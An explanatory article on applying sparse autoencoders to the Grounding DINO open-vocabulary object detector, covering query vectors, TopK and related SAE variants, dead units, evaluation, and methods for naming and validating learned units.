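# Sparse autoencoders for finding concepts in vision-language object detectors

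## What are a vision-language detector and a sparse autoencoder?

A vision-language object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image that a user names in text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the detector's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing an image. The SAE splits each activation into a few parts from a large set, and some of these parts respond to things people can recognise, such as animals or wheels. Most recent work on SAEs concerns language models, but *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) applied them to Grounding DINO, a 2023 detector that many later ones build on.

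### Boxes, classes and scores

An object detector turns an image into a list of objects. For a photograph of a woman cutting bread while a dog watches, each entry gives the coordinates of a rectangle, a class ("person", "knife" or "dog") and a confidence score. The list is usually too long. Its lower-scoring entries may include a second box around the same dog or the bread knife labeled as a spoon, so users ignore entries below a chosen score.

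To score a detector's predictions, an evaluator needs hand-drawn boxes and a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to one of them. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Even a small misalignment can lower IoU considerably. If a true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. That prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

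Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole list in one number. The evaluator sorts all predictions of "dog" in the test set from highest to lowest score, and after each one computes the precision (the share of predictions so far that match a real dog) and the recall (the share of the real dogs found so far). A second box on a dog that already has a match counts as an error. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the test set has two dogs and the detector predicts three boxes, and those with the highest and lowest scores are right. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half, and two thirds when recall reaches 1, so AP is about 0.83. If the wrong box had received the lowest score, AP would have been 1. A detector that finds every dog can therefore still have an AP below 1 if it scores a wrong box above a right one.

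Published AP figures are averages over classes, and commonly over IoU thresholds too. *FocusOVD* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects, follows the common convention that AP is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while AP50 and AP75 each use a single threshold. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Older detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. Their last layer has one output for each class, so adding a class requires retraining. The two standard test datasets also have fixed lists, with 80 categories in COCO and 1,203 in LVIS (*OV-DEIM*, 2026). Many of the LVIS categories are rare. An open-vocabulary detector takes its list as text when it is used, so a user can ask for a "bread knife" or a "dog lead" without retraining it. *VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026) distinguishes this from open-ended detection, where the system must also come up with the candidate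 names.

### Grounding DINO, from prompt to box

*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) added language to DINO, an earlier detector limited to a fixed list of object classes. DINO is a transformer, a network whose layers use attention, which gives each element a weighted mix of information from the other elements. Suppose the user supplies the kitchen photograph and the prompt "dog, knife, cup".

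Two encoders process the photograph and the prompt separately. The image encoder turns the photograph into more than 10,000 image tokens, each a vector that describes one location at one of several resolutions. The text encoder, the language model BERT, turns the prompt into text tokens, one for each word or piece of a word. Both kinds of token enter the later stages as vectors of 256 numbers. In BERT, a mask blocks attention between unrelated class names, so adding "knife" next to "dog" in the prompt does not change the vector for "dog".

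Six fusion layers then combine information from the image and text tokens. In each layer, image tokens attend to one another and text tokens attend to one another, and then each set attends to the other. When Liu and colleagues removed fusion from a small version of the model trained on one dataset, its AP on LVIS fell from 16.1 to 13.1. Fusion also makes the activations harder to interpret, because after fusion begins, the same photograph produces different vectors when the prompt changes.

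Ten thousand image tokens are too many to turn into boxes, so the detector selects 900. It takes the dot product of every image token with every text token, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The detector ranks image tokens by their largest dot product with any text token and keeps the top 900. Each of these provides the starting box for one query, a slot that becomes one proposed box with its scores. The query's content, again 256 numbers, starts from values learned in training instead of from the image token, and later layers fill it with information about the image.

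There are six such decoder layers. In each, the queries attend to one another, then to the image tokens, then to the text tokens, and finally pass through a small feed-forward network. Each step reads from and adds to a running vector for each query, called the query's residual stream. One image thus gives 900 vectors of 256 numbers at every decoder layer, and an SAE takes vectors like these as input.

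After the last layer, the detector predicts a box from each query and takes the dot product of the query's vector with every text token. A high value for "dog" labels the box as a dog. If no word gets a high value, the box ranks low. The network has no output reserved for dogs and uses the vector of the word instead. In training, an algorithm pairs each hand-drawn box with exactly one query, and the loss raises that query's dot product with the words for its object and lowers it with the other words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues applied this loss after each decoder layer as well as at the end.

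The larger version of the model reached 52.5 AP on COCO without training on any COCO images. On LVIS it reached 33.9 AP, with 38.8 on frequent categories and 22.2 on rare ones. Liu and colleagues also report that the model sometimes detects objects that are not there. It also interprets some phrases poorly. In an example from *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), the prompt is "red apple" and Grounding DINO boxes every apple in the picture.

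### Detectors that write their boxes

Nandigramwar and colleagues class Grounding DINO as a contrastive model because it recognises an object by comparing a vector from the image with vectors from the text. Generative models produce their answer as text. Some, such as GenerateU, keep a detection network to propose regions and use a language model to name them. Others, such as Florence 2 and Google's Gemini models, have no separate detection network and generate both the names and the box coordinates. For example, the vocabulary of the model in *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,000 tokens that stand for positions in the image, and the model outputs a box as a short run of these tokens after a label.

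Every decoder activation in Grounding DINO belongs to one query, and so to one box that a researcher can draw on the image. In a model that writes its boxes as text, activations belong to image patches or text tokens and are not tied to individual objects.

SAM 3 scores highest among dedicated detectors in a comparison on LVIS that Liu, Lin and Wang published in May 2026. It reaches 59.1 AP on the smaller validation set, or 60.2 with their add-on that retrieves stored visual examples, compared with 33.9 for Grounding DINO. Generative models now compete with the best dedicated detectors. Hamdi (2026) found in *LLMSeg* that Gemini 3.7 Flash, without any training for the task, often beats SAM 3 at outlining named objects. Yu and colleagues report that the version of their model that generates one token at a time averages 72.42% over 30 localisation benchmarks, compared with 71.35% for OpenAI's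 GPT-6 Astra.

SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase and returns a pixel mask and a score for every instance of it (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). Grounding DINO is much less accurate, but its design is still in use. *OPUS* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases the decoder of a new detector on Grounding DINO's but drops the early fusion of image and text.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

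Examining a detector one neuron at a time often doesn't reveal what each neuron represents. A neuron here is one of the 256 numbers in a query's vector, and the boxes for which it is largest often have nothing in particular in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as the normal condition of neurons in language models. Detectors probably have the same problem, because 256 neurons are too few for most concepts to have their own. LVIS alone lists 1,203 kinds of object, and a detector may also need to register parts, poses, materials and surroundings.

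The proposed cause is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, where each neuron is one axis, and letting those directions overlap somewhat. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, cites 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues for this idea.

Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show how superposition works. Let the concepts be arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: dog at (1, 0), knife at (−0.5, 0.87) and cup at (−0.5, −0.87). If only the dog is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with the dog arrow is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. Two numbers can therefore distinguish three concepts. But the first neuron changes with all three, so someone who studied it alone would not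 find a single concept that it represents. If dog, knife and cup are all present in equal strength, the arrows add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts occur together, which is roughly true of a single box in a photograph. In 256 dimensions there is room for far more than 256 directions that are almost at right angles.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Training a detector does not force each concept to align with a single neuron, so even a network with only a few concepts could spread each one across several neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mix of concepts, just as it would under superposition.

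Both explanations assume that a concept is a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Nandigramwar and colleagues add that concepts become easier to separate with a simple linear model in deeper layers. Under this hypothesis, the strength of a concept in an activation is how far the vector extends along the concept's direction, which a dot product measures. Grounding DINO's design comes close to this for the classes in the prompt, because it identifies a class by a dot product with a word's vector, and its training applies that test after every decoder layer. The hypothesis remains an assumption for anything else that a query's vector may carry, such as that the dog is lying down or that a hand holds the knife. Some doubt the hypothesis, including Smith, whose essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* is one of the two works that Nandigramwar and colleagues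 cite for it.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If concepts are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Autoencoders used for compression have a hidden layer smaller than the input. A sparse autoencoder usually has a hidden layer much larger than the input, but only a few of its units may be active at a time. The reason, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a dataset may span a great many concepts while any one example contains few.

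Each unit has its own direction in the detector's activation space, and together these directions form the SAE's dictionary. To approximate the query vector for the dog, the SAE activates a few units, multiplies each one's direction by that unit's strength, and adds the results. Ideally, one unit would stand for dogs, another for fur, and a third for something partly hidden behind a table. The SAE is trained without concept labels to approximate vectors closely using few units. People, or a language model they use, look for the units' meanings afterwards.

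Peng and colleagues distinguish a unit's activation, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that someone can describe in words and that an input may or may not have. A unit is interpretable, or monosemantic, when its activation tracks the presence of one concept. Early studies of a small language model found such units for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Training does not guarantee that every unit will be interpretable. The SAE's reconstruction is also never perfect, so it misses some of what the detector computes.

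A unit can match a concept closely even if the detector doesn't use that concept. Suppose a unit is active on every box that contains a dog and on no other box. The detector's activations at that layer then carry information about dogs, but the later layers may not use it. The SAE learns to copy activations, without regard to the detector's final output, so it may learn a unit for a direction along which activations vary a lot even if the rest of the network ignores that direction. For example, a query's vector might record whether a photograph was taken indoors. A unit that tracked this would look meaningful even if the detector would produce the same boxes and scores without that information.

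To find out whether the detector uses the direction, a researcher has to set the unit to zero (ablation) or to a chosen value (steering), put the altered activation back, let the detector finish, and compare the boxes and scores with those from the unaltered run. If the dog's score drops and the cup's stays the same, the detector was probably relying on that direction to recognise the dog. Peng and colleagues describe a well-known example in which Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model and manipulated it to produce a chatbot that worked the bridge into every answer. Nandigramwar and colleagues named units in Grounding DINO from the boxes that activated them most, which can show what a unit responds to but not whether the detector depends on it.

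## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on a detector?

A researcher first runs the detector on many images and saves the vectors it computes at one layer, then trains the SAE on those vectors without running the detector again. BlueGlass, the open-source software that Nandigramwar and colleagues built for their study, handles both steps.

### Recording the queries

An SAE is trained on vectors from one point in the network, so researchers must choose a layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors from three quarters or five sixths of the way through OpenAI's language models. They expected a layer there to contain many concepts without being specialised for the model's output. Nandigramwar and colleagues used layer 4 of Grounding DINO's six decoder layers, which is at a similar depth.

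BlueGlass reads a detector's vectors at places it calls access points. Its interceptor wraps the detector and defines these points. For standard architectures, the interceptor attaches to the layers automatically. For others, the user inserts calls into the detector's code. While the detector runs, a recorder copies the vectors at each access point. Detectors differ in the shape and format of their outputs, so an aligner converts the copies to a common layout. The storage component then writes them to disk as Parquet files, which load quickly during training.

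Layer numbers can cause mistakes at this stage. A folder name in Intel Labs' *BlueLens*, a public collection of such recordings, starts with "layer_0", while the diagram on a poster by Nandigramwar and colleagues starts at layer 1. "Layer 4" could therefore mean the fourth layer or the fifth.

Intel Labs' *Dataset Card for BlueLense* (2025) lists more than 100 million training samples, recorded from the smaller Grounding DINO model on COCO images. COCO's training split has about 118,000 images, and 900 queries per image give about 106 million vectors. At four bytes per number, the vectors from one access point take up about 109 gigabytes. The whole dataset covers several access points and takes up 2.01 terabytes. The card lists SAEs among the dataset's intended uses but does not specify whether the SAE in the BlueGlass paper was trained on these files.

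The researcher also has to choose a prompt, because the query vectors depend on it. When Liu and colleagues removed only the decoder's attention to text from a small version of the model, AP on LVIS fell by 1.8. An SAE trained on vectors recorded with COCO's 80 class names as the prompt might reconstruct vectors poorly when the prompt is "bread knife". This is an inference from the architecture rather than a measured result, but it is a good reason to publish the prompt with the SAE.

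### What a query vector contains

Many SAEs for image models are trained on patch vectors, each of which corresponds to a fixed square of the image. A detector's query isn't tied to one location in this way, and because it attends to the whole image, its vector may also contain information about things outside its box.

A COCO photograph has about seven labelled objects, and in training the detector matches each with one query, so roughly 893 of the 900 queries end as background or duplicates. These contribute little to the detector's accuracy. Nandigramwar and colleagues tested this on a small COCO subset with GenerateU, which also proposes 900 boxes. They measured 44.5 AP with all 900 predictions, 44.3 with the best 100, and 40.9 with the best 10.

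If a researcher saves every query, more than 99% of the training vectors come from queries with no labelled object of their own. An SAE that minimises average error could devote many of its units to kinds of background. Large objects with many duplicate queries would also count for more than small objects with one. The researcher could instead keep only queries above a certain score, but the SAE would then be unreliable on the queries the detector rejected, including those for objects it missed. The BlueGlass paper does not test how much the choice of queries matters in practice.

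Class and position are also mixed together, because the detector computes both class scores and box adjustments from the same 256 numbers. Nandigramwar and colleagues trained one linear probe for class and another for box coordinates on the same decoder vectors. Some position information is stored separately, in a box that each query carries and the decoder layers refine, which the SAE does not receive. Still, an SAE could plausibly learn units for tall, narrow boxes or for objects at the left edge of the image. If a unit's strongest examples are all giraffes, it may respond to giraffes or to tall boxes. Plotting the unit's activation against the box's height and width would help to distinguish the two.

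### Encoder, TopK and decoder

Before training, the researcher normalises the vectors so that long ones do not dominate the error. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then scale the vector to length 1. Nandigramwar and colleagues also normalise their vectors but do not say how.

Let x be a normalised vector of d numbers, and let the SAE have m units. The TopK SAE that Nandigramwar and colleagues trained follows the design of Gao and colleagues, which has two steps:

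z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a matrix with one row per unit, and b is a vector of d learned numbers that starts near the centre of the data. Multiplying E by x − b gives one score per unit. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives the list of strengths z. The columns of the decoder matrix D are the units' directions, so Dz is the sum of the active units' directions, weighted by their strengths. Adding b back gives the reconstruction, x̂.

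The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the input vector x and its reconstruction x̂, ‖x − x̂‖². Each training step computes the average loss over a batch of vectors and adjusts E, D and b slightly to reduce it. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 vectors, where earlier work had used 2,048 or 4,096. A batch of 4,096 query vectors read in order comes from fewer than five images, so it is sensible to shuffle vectors from different images first.

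In a small example, the activation is x = (3.2, 2.8, 1.2, 0.8), and the SAE has eight units and k = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, x is not scaled to length 1, b is zero, and each unit's encoder row equals its direction.

| Unit | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0 |
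| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | −4.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 7 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 contributes 4 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (2, 2, 2, 2) and unit 2 contributes (1, 1, −1, −1), so the reconstruction is (3, 3, 1, 1). The error is (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2). Its squares sum to 0.16, compared with 20.16 for the activation, so two units account for more than 99% of the activation's squared length even though all four of its numbers are well above zero.

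### Units that never activate

With TopK, only the k units that stay active for a vector affect its reconstruction, so training adjusts only those units. A unit that never ranks among the top k gets no adjustments and may stay inactive for the rest of training, in which case it is called dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units became dead when they took no countermeasures.

They used two remedies. The first is to start each unit's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that at the beginning a unit responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The second is an auxiliary loss that gives dead units the remaining error to work on. Let r = x − x̂ be that error. The SAE takes the highest-scoring dead units and uses them to make an estimate r̂ of the error. The total loss is then:

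‖x − x̂‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²

The weight α is small, typically 1/32. The number of dead units used is usually a power of two near half the vector length, which for Grounding DINO would be 128. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the computation needed for training. With both remedies, only 7% of the 16 million units were dead in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. Nandigramwar and colleagues used the same auxiliary loss.

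Suppose unit 3 in the example above is dead. Its score is 0.4, so it would contribute 0.4 × (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) = (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which equals the error that units 1 and 2 left. If unit 3 pointed in a slightly different direction, the auxiliary loss would turn it towards the direction of this error. Once unit 3 fits an error that is common in the data, it has a better chance of ranking in the top k for some other activation.

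Gao and colleagues typically call a unit dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million vectors. In Grounding DINO, 10 million queries come from only about 11,000 images, so a unit for an object that appears in one image in 20,000 could be flagged as dead even if it works properly. For a detector, it would make more sense to set this limit in images.

### What the other variants change

BlueGlass also includes ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The ReLU version is older. It replaces TopK with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and it encourages sparsity through a penalty in the loss:

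‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

This is called an L1 penalty. The researcher can't set the number of active units directly and has to try different values of λ until the number is acceptable. The penalty also makes every strength too small. In the example, with λ = 1, the loss is lowest when units 1 and 2 have strengths of 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 2. The same two units are active, but the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.66. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct language model activations better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active units, and that the gap grows with the size of the SAE.

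An L1 penalty also lets the SAE reduce its loss without becoming sparser. If the SAE halves every strength and doubles the length of every direction, the penalty halves but the reconstruction stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Gao and colleagues still rescale the directions after every training step because it slightly improves reconstruction.

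TopK gives every vector the same number of active units, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. BatchTopK instead fixes the total for a whole batch, so the number can vary between vectors. With 1,000 vectors and k = 32, it keeps the 32,000 largest strengths in the batch. This could suit a detector, since a query on an empty wall may need far fewer units than a query on a person holding a phone. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on detector queries. In the Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, BatchTopK did slightly better than TopK on four models that turn images and text into vectors but do not draw boxes.

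A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss so that it adds up the errors from reconstructing the activation with nested groups of units. With 2,048 units, for instance, the groups could be the first 256, the first 512, the first 1,024, and all 2,048. This is meant to keep broad concepts from being split among narrower units. In an ordinary SAE, an "animal" unit may stop responding to dogs once there is a "dog" unit, because the dog unit's direction can include whatever dogs share with other animals. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 256 units also have to reconstruct the activation without any later dog unit, which encourages training to keep a general animal unit among them.

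The choice of variant can affect which concepts a researcher finds. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several variants, each with 1,000 units, on images of handwritten digits. The ReLU SAE learned units that looked like whole digits, while TopK and BatchTopK learned pen strokes, and both are reasonable ways to divide up the images.

Costa and colleagues also identify a weakness shared by these designs. The encoder scores all units at once, which works well only if their directions are nearly at right angles. Suppose unit 8 in the example pointed along (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) instead. Its score would be 4.24, so TopK would keep units 8 and 1. Because these two directions overlap, the SAE would count the shared part twice, giving a reconstruction of about (5.39, 4.54, 2, 2) and a squared error of 9.9. Training reduces such errors partly by moving directions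 apart, even if the concepts overlap, as "dog" and "fur" presumably do.

Costa and colleagues' alternative picks one unit, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next unit based on what is left. In the example, this gives unit 8 a strength of 4.24 and unit 1 a strength of only 1.03, and the squared error falls to about 1.1. The method reconstructed the digit images better than the other methods did at every number of active units tested.

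### Sizes for a real detector

The number of units is the vector length multiplied by the expansion factor. Nandigramwar and colleagues give this formula but don't report the expansion factor, k, or the reconstruction error in their paper. Anyone repeating the study would have to look for the settings in the project's public code.

An example configuration in a software library from OpenMOSS, an interpretability group, uses an expansion factor of 8 and k = 64 for vectors of 768 numbers. Grounding DINO's query vectors have 256 numbers, so the same factor would give 2,048 units. With k = 32, about 1.6% of the units would be active for each query, and each unit would be active on an average of about 14 of the 900 queries in an image. The encoder and decoder would each have 524,288 weights, for a total of just over a million, compared with 172 million in the smaller version of the detector.

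A larger k gives better reconstructions, but the task becomes trivial as k approaches the vector length, because 256 independent directions are enough to build any vector of 256 numbers. In tests on GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, Gao and colleagues found that units in SAEs with k = 512 had less interpretable effects on the model's output.

More units allow finer distinctions but require more training data. For GPT-2 small, the number of training vectors needed grew roughly as the number of units raised to the power 0.6. If detectors behave similarly, four times as many units would need about 2.3 times as many vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that training is also sensitive to the starting values, the strength of the sparsity constraint and the scaling of the directions, so a single run may not be representative.

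### Checking the trained SAE

The first thing to report is the reconstruction error on images not used in training. The raw error depends on the scale of the vectors, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation. The result is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the average. For a detector, the error on queries matched to an object should be reported separately, since the other queries could hide a poor result in the overall average. A low error does not guarantee meaningful units. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct every activation perfectly with k = 1 by having a unit for each one.

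A report should also give the number of active units per input, the share of dead units, and the threshold for calling a unit dead. In a TopK SAE, the number of active units is k, so how often each unit is active is more informative. A unit that responds to almost every query is unlikely to represent a particular kind of object.

The remaining check is to replace the detector's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the detector, and measure AP. This check matters because an SAE can have a small average error and still lose details that later layers use. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports a similar test on the language model GPT-2 XL. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06 with the reconstructions, and to more than 10 with zeros in place of the activations. By that measure, the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the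 model's performance, although most of its units were dead.

Such percentages can be misleading because they compare the SAE's reconstructions with zeros, which are a very low standard. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on the same measure, but GPT-4 using its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

BlueGlass can run this check on a detector. Its patcher can insert a trained SAE into the original model and measure the model's performance again, according to Nandigramwar and colleagues. They report 48.5 AP on COCO for the unmodified Grounding DINO but give no figure with the SAE inserted.

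Even a high AP would need a comparison. After a replacement at layer 4, layers 5 and 6 attend to the image and the prompt again, and each query keeps the box that earlier layers computed, so the detector might correct some of the error the replacement introduces. A useful test would also measure AP with every layer 4 vector replaced by the average one. If AP stayed high, a high AP with the SAE's reconstructions would be weak evidence that the SAE had captured what the detector uses.

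## How is a unit given a name, and how is the name checked?

The units of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no names. To name a unit, a researcher looks at inputs that activate it, writes a short description of what they share, and tests that description on other inputs.

### Looking at the strongest examples

Units are usually named by dataset attribution. The researcher runs the model on a set of images, records the unit's activation for each one, and displays the images with the strongest activations. A person then looks for something these images have in common. If they show a bus wheel, a bicycle wheel and a cartwheel, the person names the unit "wheel".

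In Grounding DINO, each example is a query's box drawn on an image. For an image encoder, which turns an image into vectors without locating objects, the examples are patches or whole images.

Nandigramwar and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on COCO's validation images, looked at the 64 boxes where each unit was most active, and chose names such as "animals" and "hands". The validation set has 5,000 images, or 4.5 million queries. In an SAE with 2,048 units, 32 of them active per query, the average unit would be active on about 70,000 queries, so the 64 boxes would be less than 0.1% of the queries that activate it.

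Several of a detector's queries often end on the same object, so the top 64 could include many boxes around one giraffe unless the researcher keeps only the strongest box per image. It is also safer to show the box within the whole photograph, because a tight crop hides the surroundings, which may have influenced the query's vector.

Naming all 2,048 units this way means looking at about 131,000 boxes. At one minute per unit, that takes 34 hours, and some SAEs have hundreds of times as many units.

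### Names from a multimodal model

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can name units instead of a person. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (2026). They showed GPT-4.1 some images that activated a unit and others that did not, and asked it to name the one visual concept that appeared only in the first group. The units came from SAEs trained on image encoders, and the images were computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite photographs.

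Each name was scored by asking GPT-4.1 whether it applied to new images and comparing the answers with the unit's activations. Guessing would score 50%. Increasing the number of examples from 1 to 24 raised the average score from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite photographs.

The score also depended on the images without the concept. For faces, it was 62.0% with no such images, 65.9% with randomly chosen ones, and 67.2% with generated pairs of faces meant to differ only in the concept. For tissue and satellite photographs, random images did better than generated pairs. Meissen and colleagues suggest that this is because glasses can be removed from a face, but it is unclear what a satellite photograph of open water should show without the water.

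For a detector, random boxes would mostly contain background, so the names "wheel", "vehicle" and "metal object" would all separate bus wheels from patches of sky. Boxes around vehicles with hidden wheels would be more informative but may be hard to find. When Meissen and colleagues searched their datasets for images that differed mainly in the concept, the resulting names scored lower than those based on random images.

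Many names were poor even with good settings. Of 512 units in the SAE for faces, 281 scored below 75% both with random images and with generated pairs. One of these, "Neutral or Negative Facial Expressions", scored 45%.

### Names from word vectors

A unit can also be named without anyone looking at images. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) did this for CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Because words and images share one space, an SAE unit's direction can be compared directly with a word's vector.

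Let p be the unit's direction and T(v) the text encoder's vector for the word v. The name is the word with the highest cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

name = the v that maximises p · T(v) / (‖p‖ ‖T(v)‖)

The vocabulary was the 20,000 most frequent English words. To check the names, Rao and colleagues asked people whether a unit's top images shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. SAE units generally did better than CLIP's own neurons on both questions. A unit's top images had less in common when its similarity to its name was low, so low similarity is a useful warning.

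The method always returns a word, even when a unit has no clear concept or its concept is missing from the vocabulary. For example, two units received a name for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two terms to the vocabulary gave each unit the right name. When Rao and colleagues instead removed the word "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these types.

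They also tested whether the concepts were accurate enough to be useful. They trained a classifier on SAE units using photographs in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. They then discarded every unit not related to birds, including those for backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land.

Grounding DINO also compares image vectors with word vectors, so the method might work for units that correspond to classes in the prompt. But its fusion layers give "wheel" a different vector in each photograph, so a researcher would first have to average that vector over many images. The method seems less likely to work for a concept such as "partly hidden", which the detector is never trained to compare with a word.

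### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The strongest examples may not be typical. A unit's top 64 boxes could all show bicycle wheels while its weaker activations include plates, clocks and pizzas. The right name would then be "round object". Meissen and colleagues found evidence of this problem in real images. Names based only on the most extreme examples scored 63.6% for tissue and 65.0% for satellite photographs. Sampling from a wider range, starting at the 40th or 50th percentile of the unit's active images, raised these scores to 69.9% and 71.2%. In their example, a unit for pale staining of tissue may respond most strongly to empty slides. For computer-generated faces, which have few such outliers, strong examples worked better than a wide range.

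A name can also be wrong because several attributes usually occur together. Boxes that contain zebras tend to show stripes, four legs and grass, and a unit could respond to any of these. A person who sees only zebras will probably name the unit "zebra". Testing the unit on boxes with striped shirts or with horses on grass would help show which attribute it responds to.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes the unit that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label in an SAE for an image encoder. Its four top images were all about tennis, and one had neither the label nor a visible ball. The unit seems to respond to tennis scenes rather than to balls.

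Language models make similar mistakes. Meissen and colleagues tested their method on directions they had trained to detect known attributes of faces. GPT-4.1 correctly named "eyeglasses" and "beard", but described "dark hair" as visible hair without a head covering and "red lipstick" as dark or black lipstick.

### Where a unit is active and what activates it

A unit can be active on one part of an image because of something in another part. Attention moves information around the image, so the vector for a patch of floor may contain information about a face. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in CLIP's image encoder in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. A unit they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused the activation. The unit was active only when the pills appeared together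 with a frowning face.

One method starts from a single activation of a unit and works backwards through the SAE and the encoder, dividing the activation among the image patches that contributed to it. A test of the result starts with a blank image and inserts the original patches one by one, most important first. Ranking patches by their estimated contribution restored the unit's activation faster than ranking them by where the unit was active. This is causal evidence because the test changes the input, although a mostly blank image is unlike anything the encoder saw in training.

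Han and colleagues then examined the first 100 units at each layer by hand. Few units in the early layers were most active away from what caused them to activate, but about 14% were at layer 22, near the end of the network. These units often represented abstract concepts, such as "three". The 14% figure depends on subjective judgements about a small sample. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the SAEs were of the Matryoshka type, whose first units tend to learn broad concepts.

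The 14% figure may not hold for detectors, but the same problem is relevant when interpreting a query's box. The box marks where the detector places an object, but the query's vector also draws on the rest of the image, the other queries and the prompt. Suppose a unit is active on a box around a dark, blurry shape, and someone names the unit "car". The unit may be responding to the road around the shape, or to the word "car" in the prompt.

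A researcher could test whether the contents of the box are enough to activate the unit by covering everything outside the box and running the detector again. Covering the inside of the box instead would test whether the surroundings are enough, and removing "car" from the prompt would test the effect of the text. The detector chooses its 900 queries again on each run, so the researcher would have to find the query whose new box best overlaps the old one.

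### Measuring whether a unit's examples are alike

Before naming a unit, it is useful to check whether its examples have anything in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues) proposed the MonoSemanticity score (MS) for this. It measures the similarity between the images that activate a unit, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly.

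First, the unit's activations are rescaled so that the weakest in the dataset becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. Call the result for image n aₙ. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, supplies a vector for each image, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m. The score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two images of wheels, and 0.1 on an image of a pizza. The wheel images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the pizza image has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 to them. The three pairs get weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, which gives an MS of 0.76. If the activation on the pizza image were 1, the MS would fall to 0.38.

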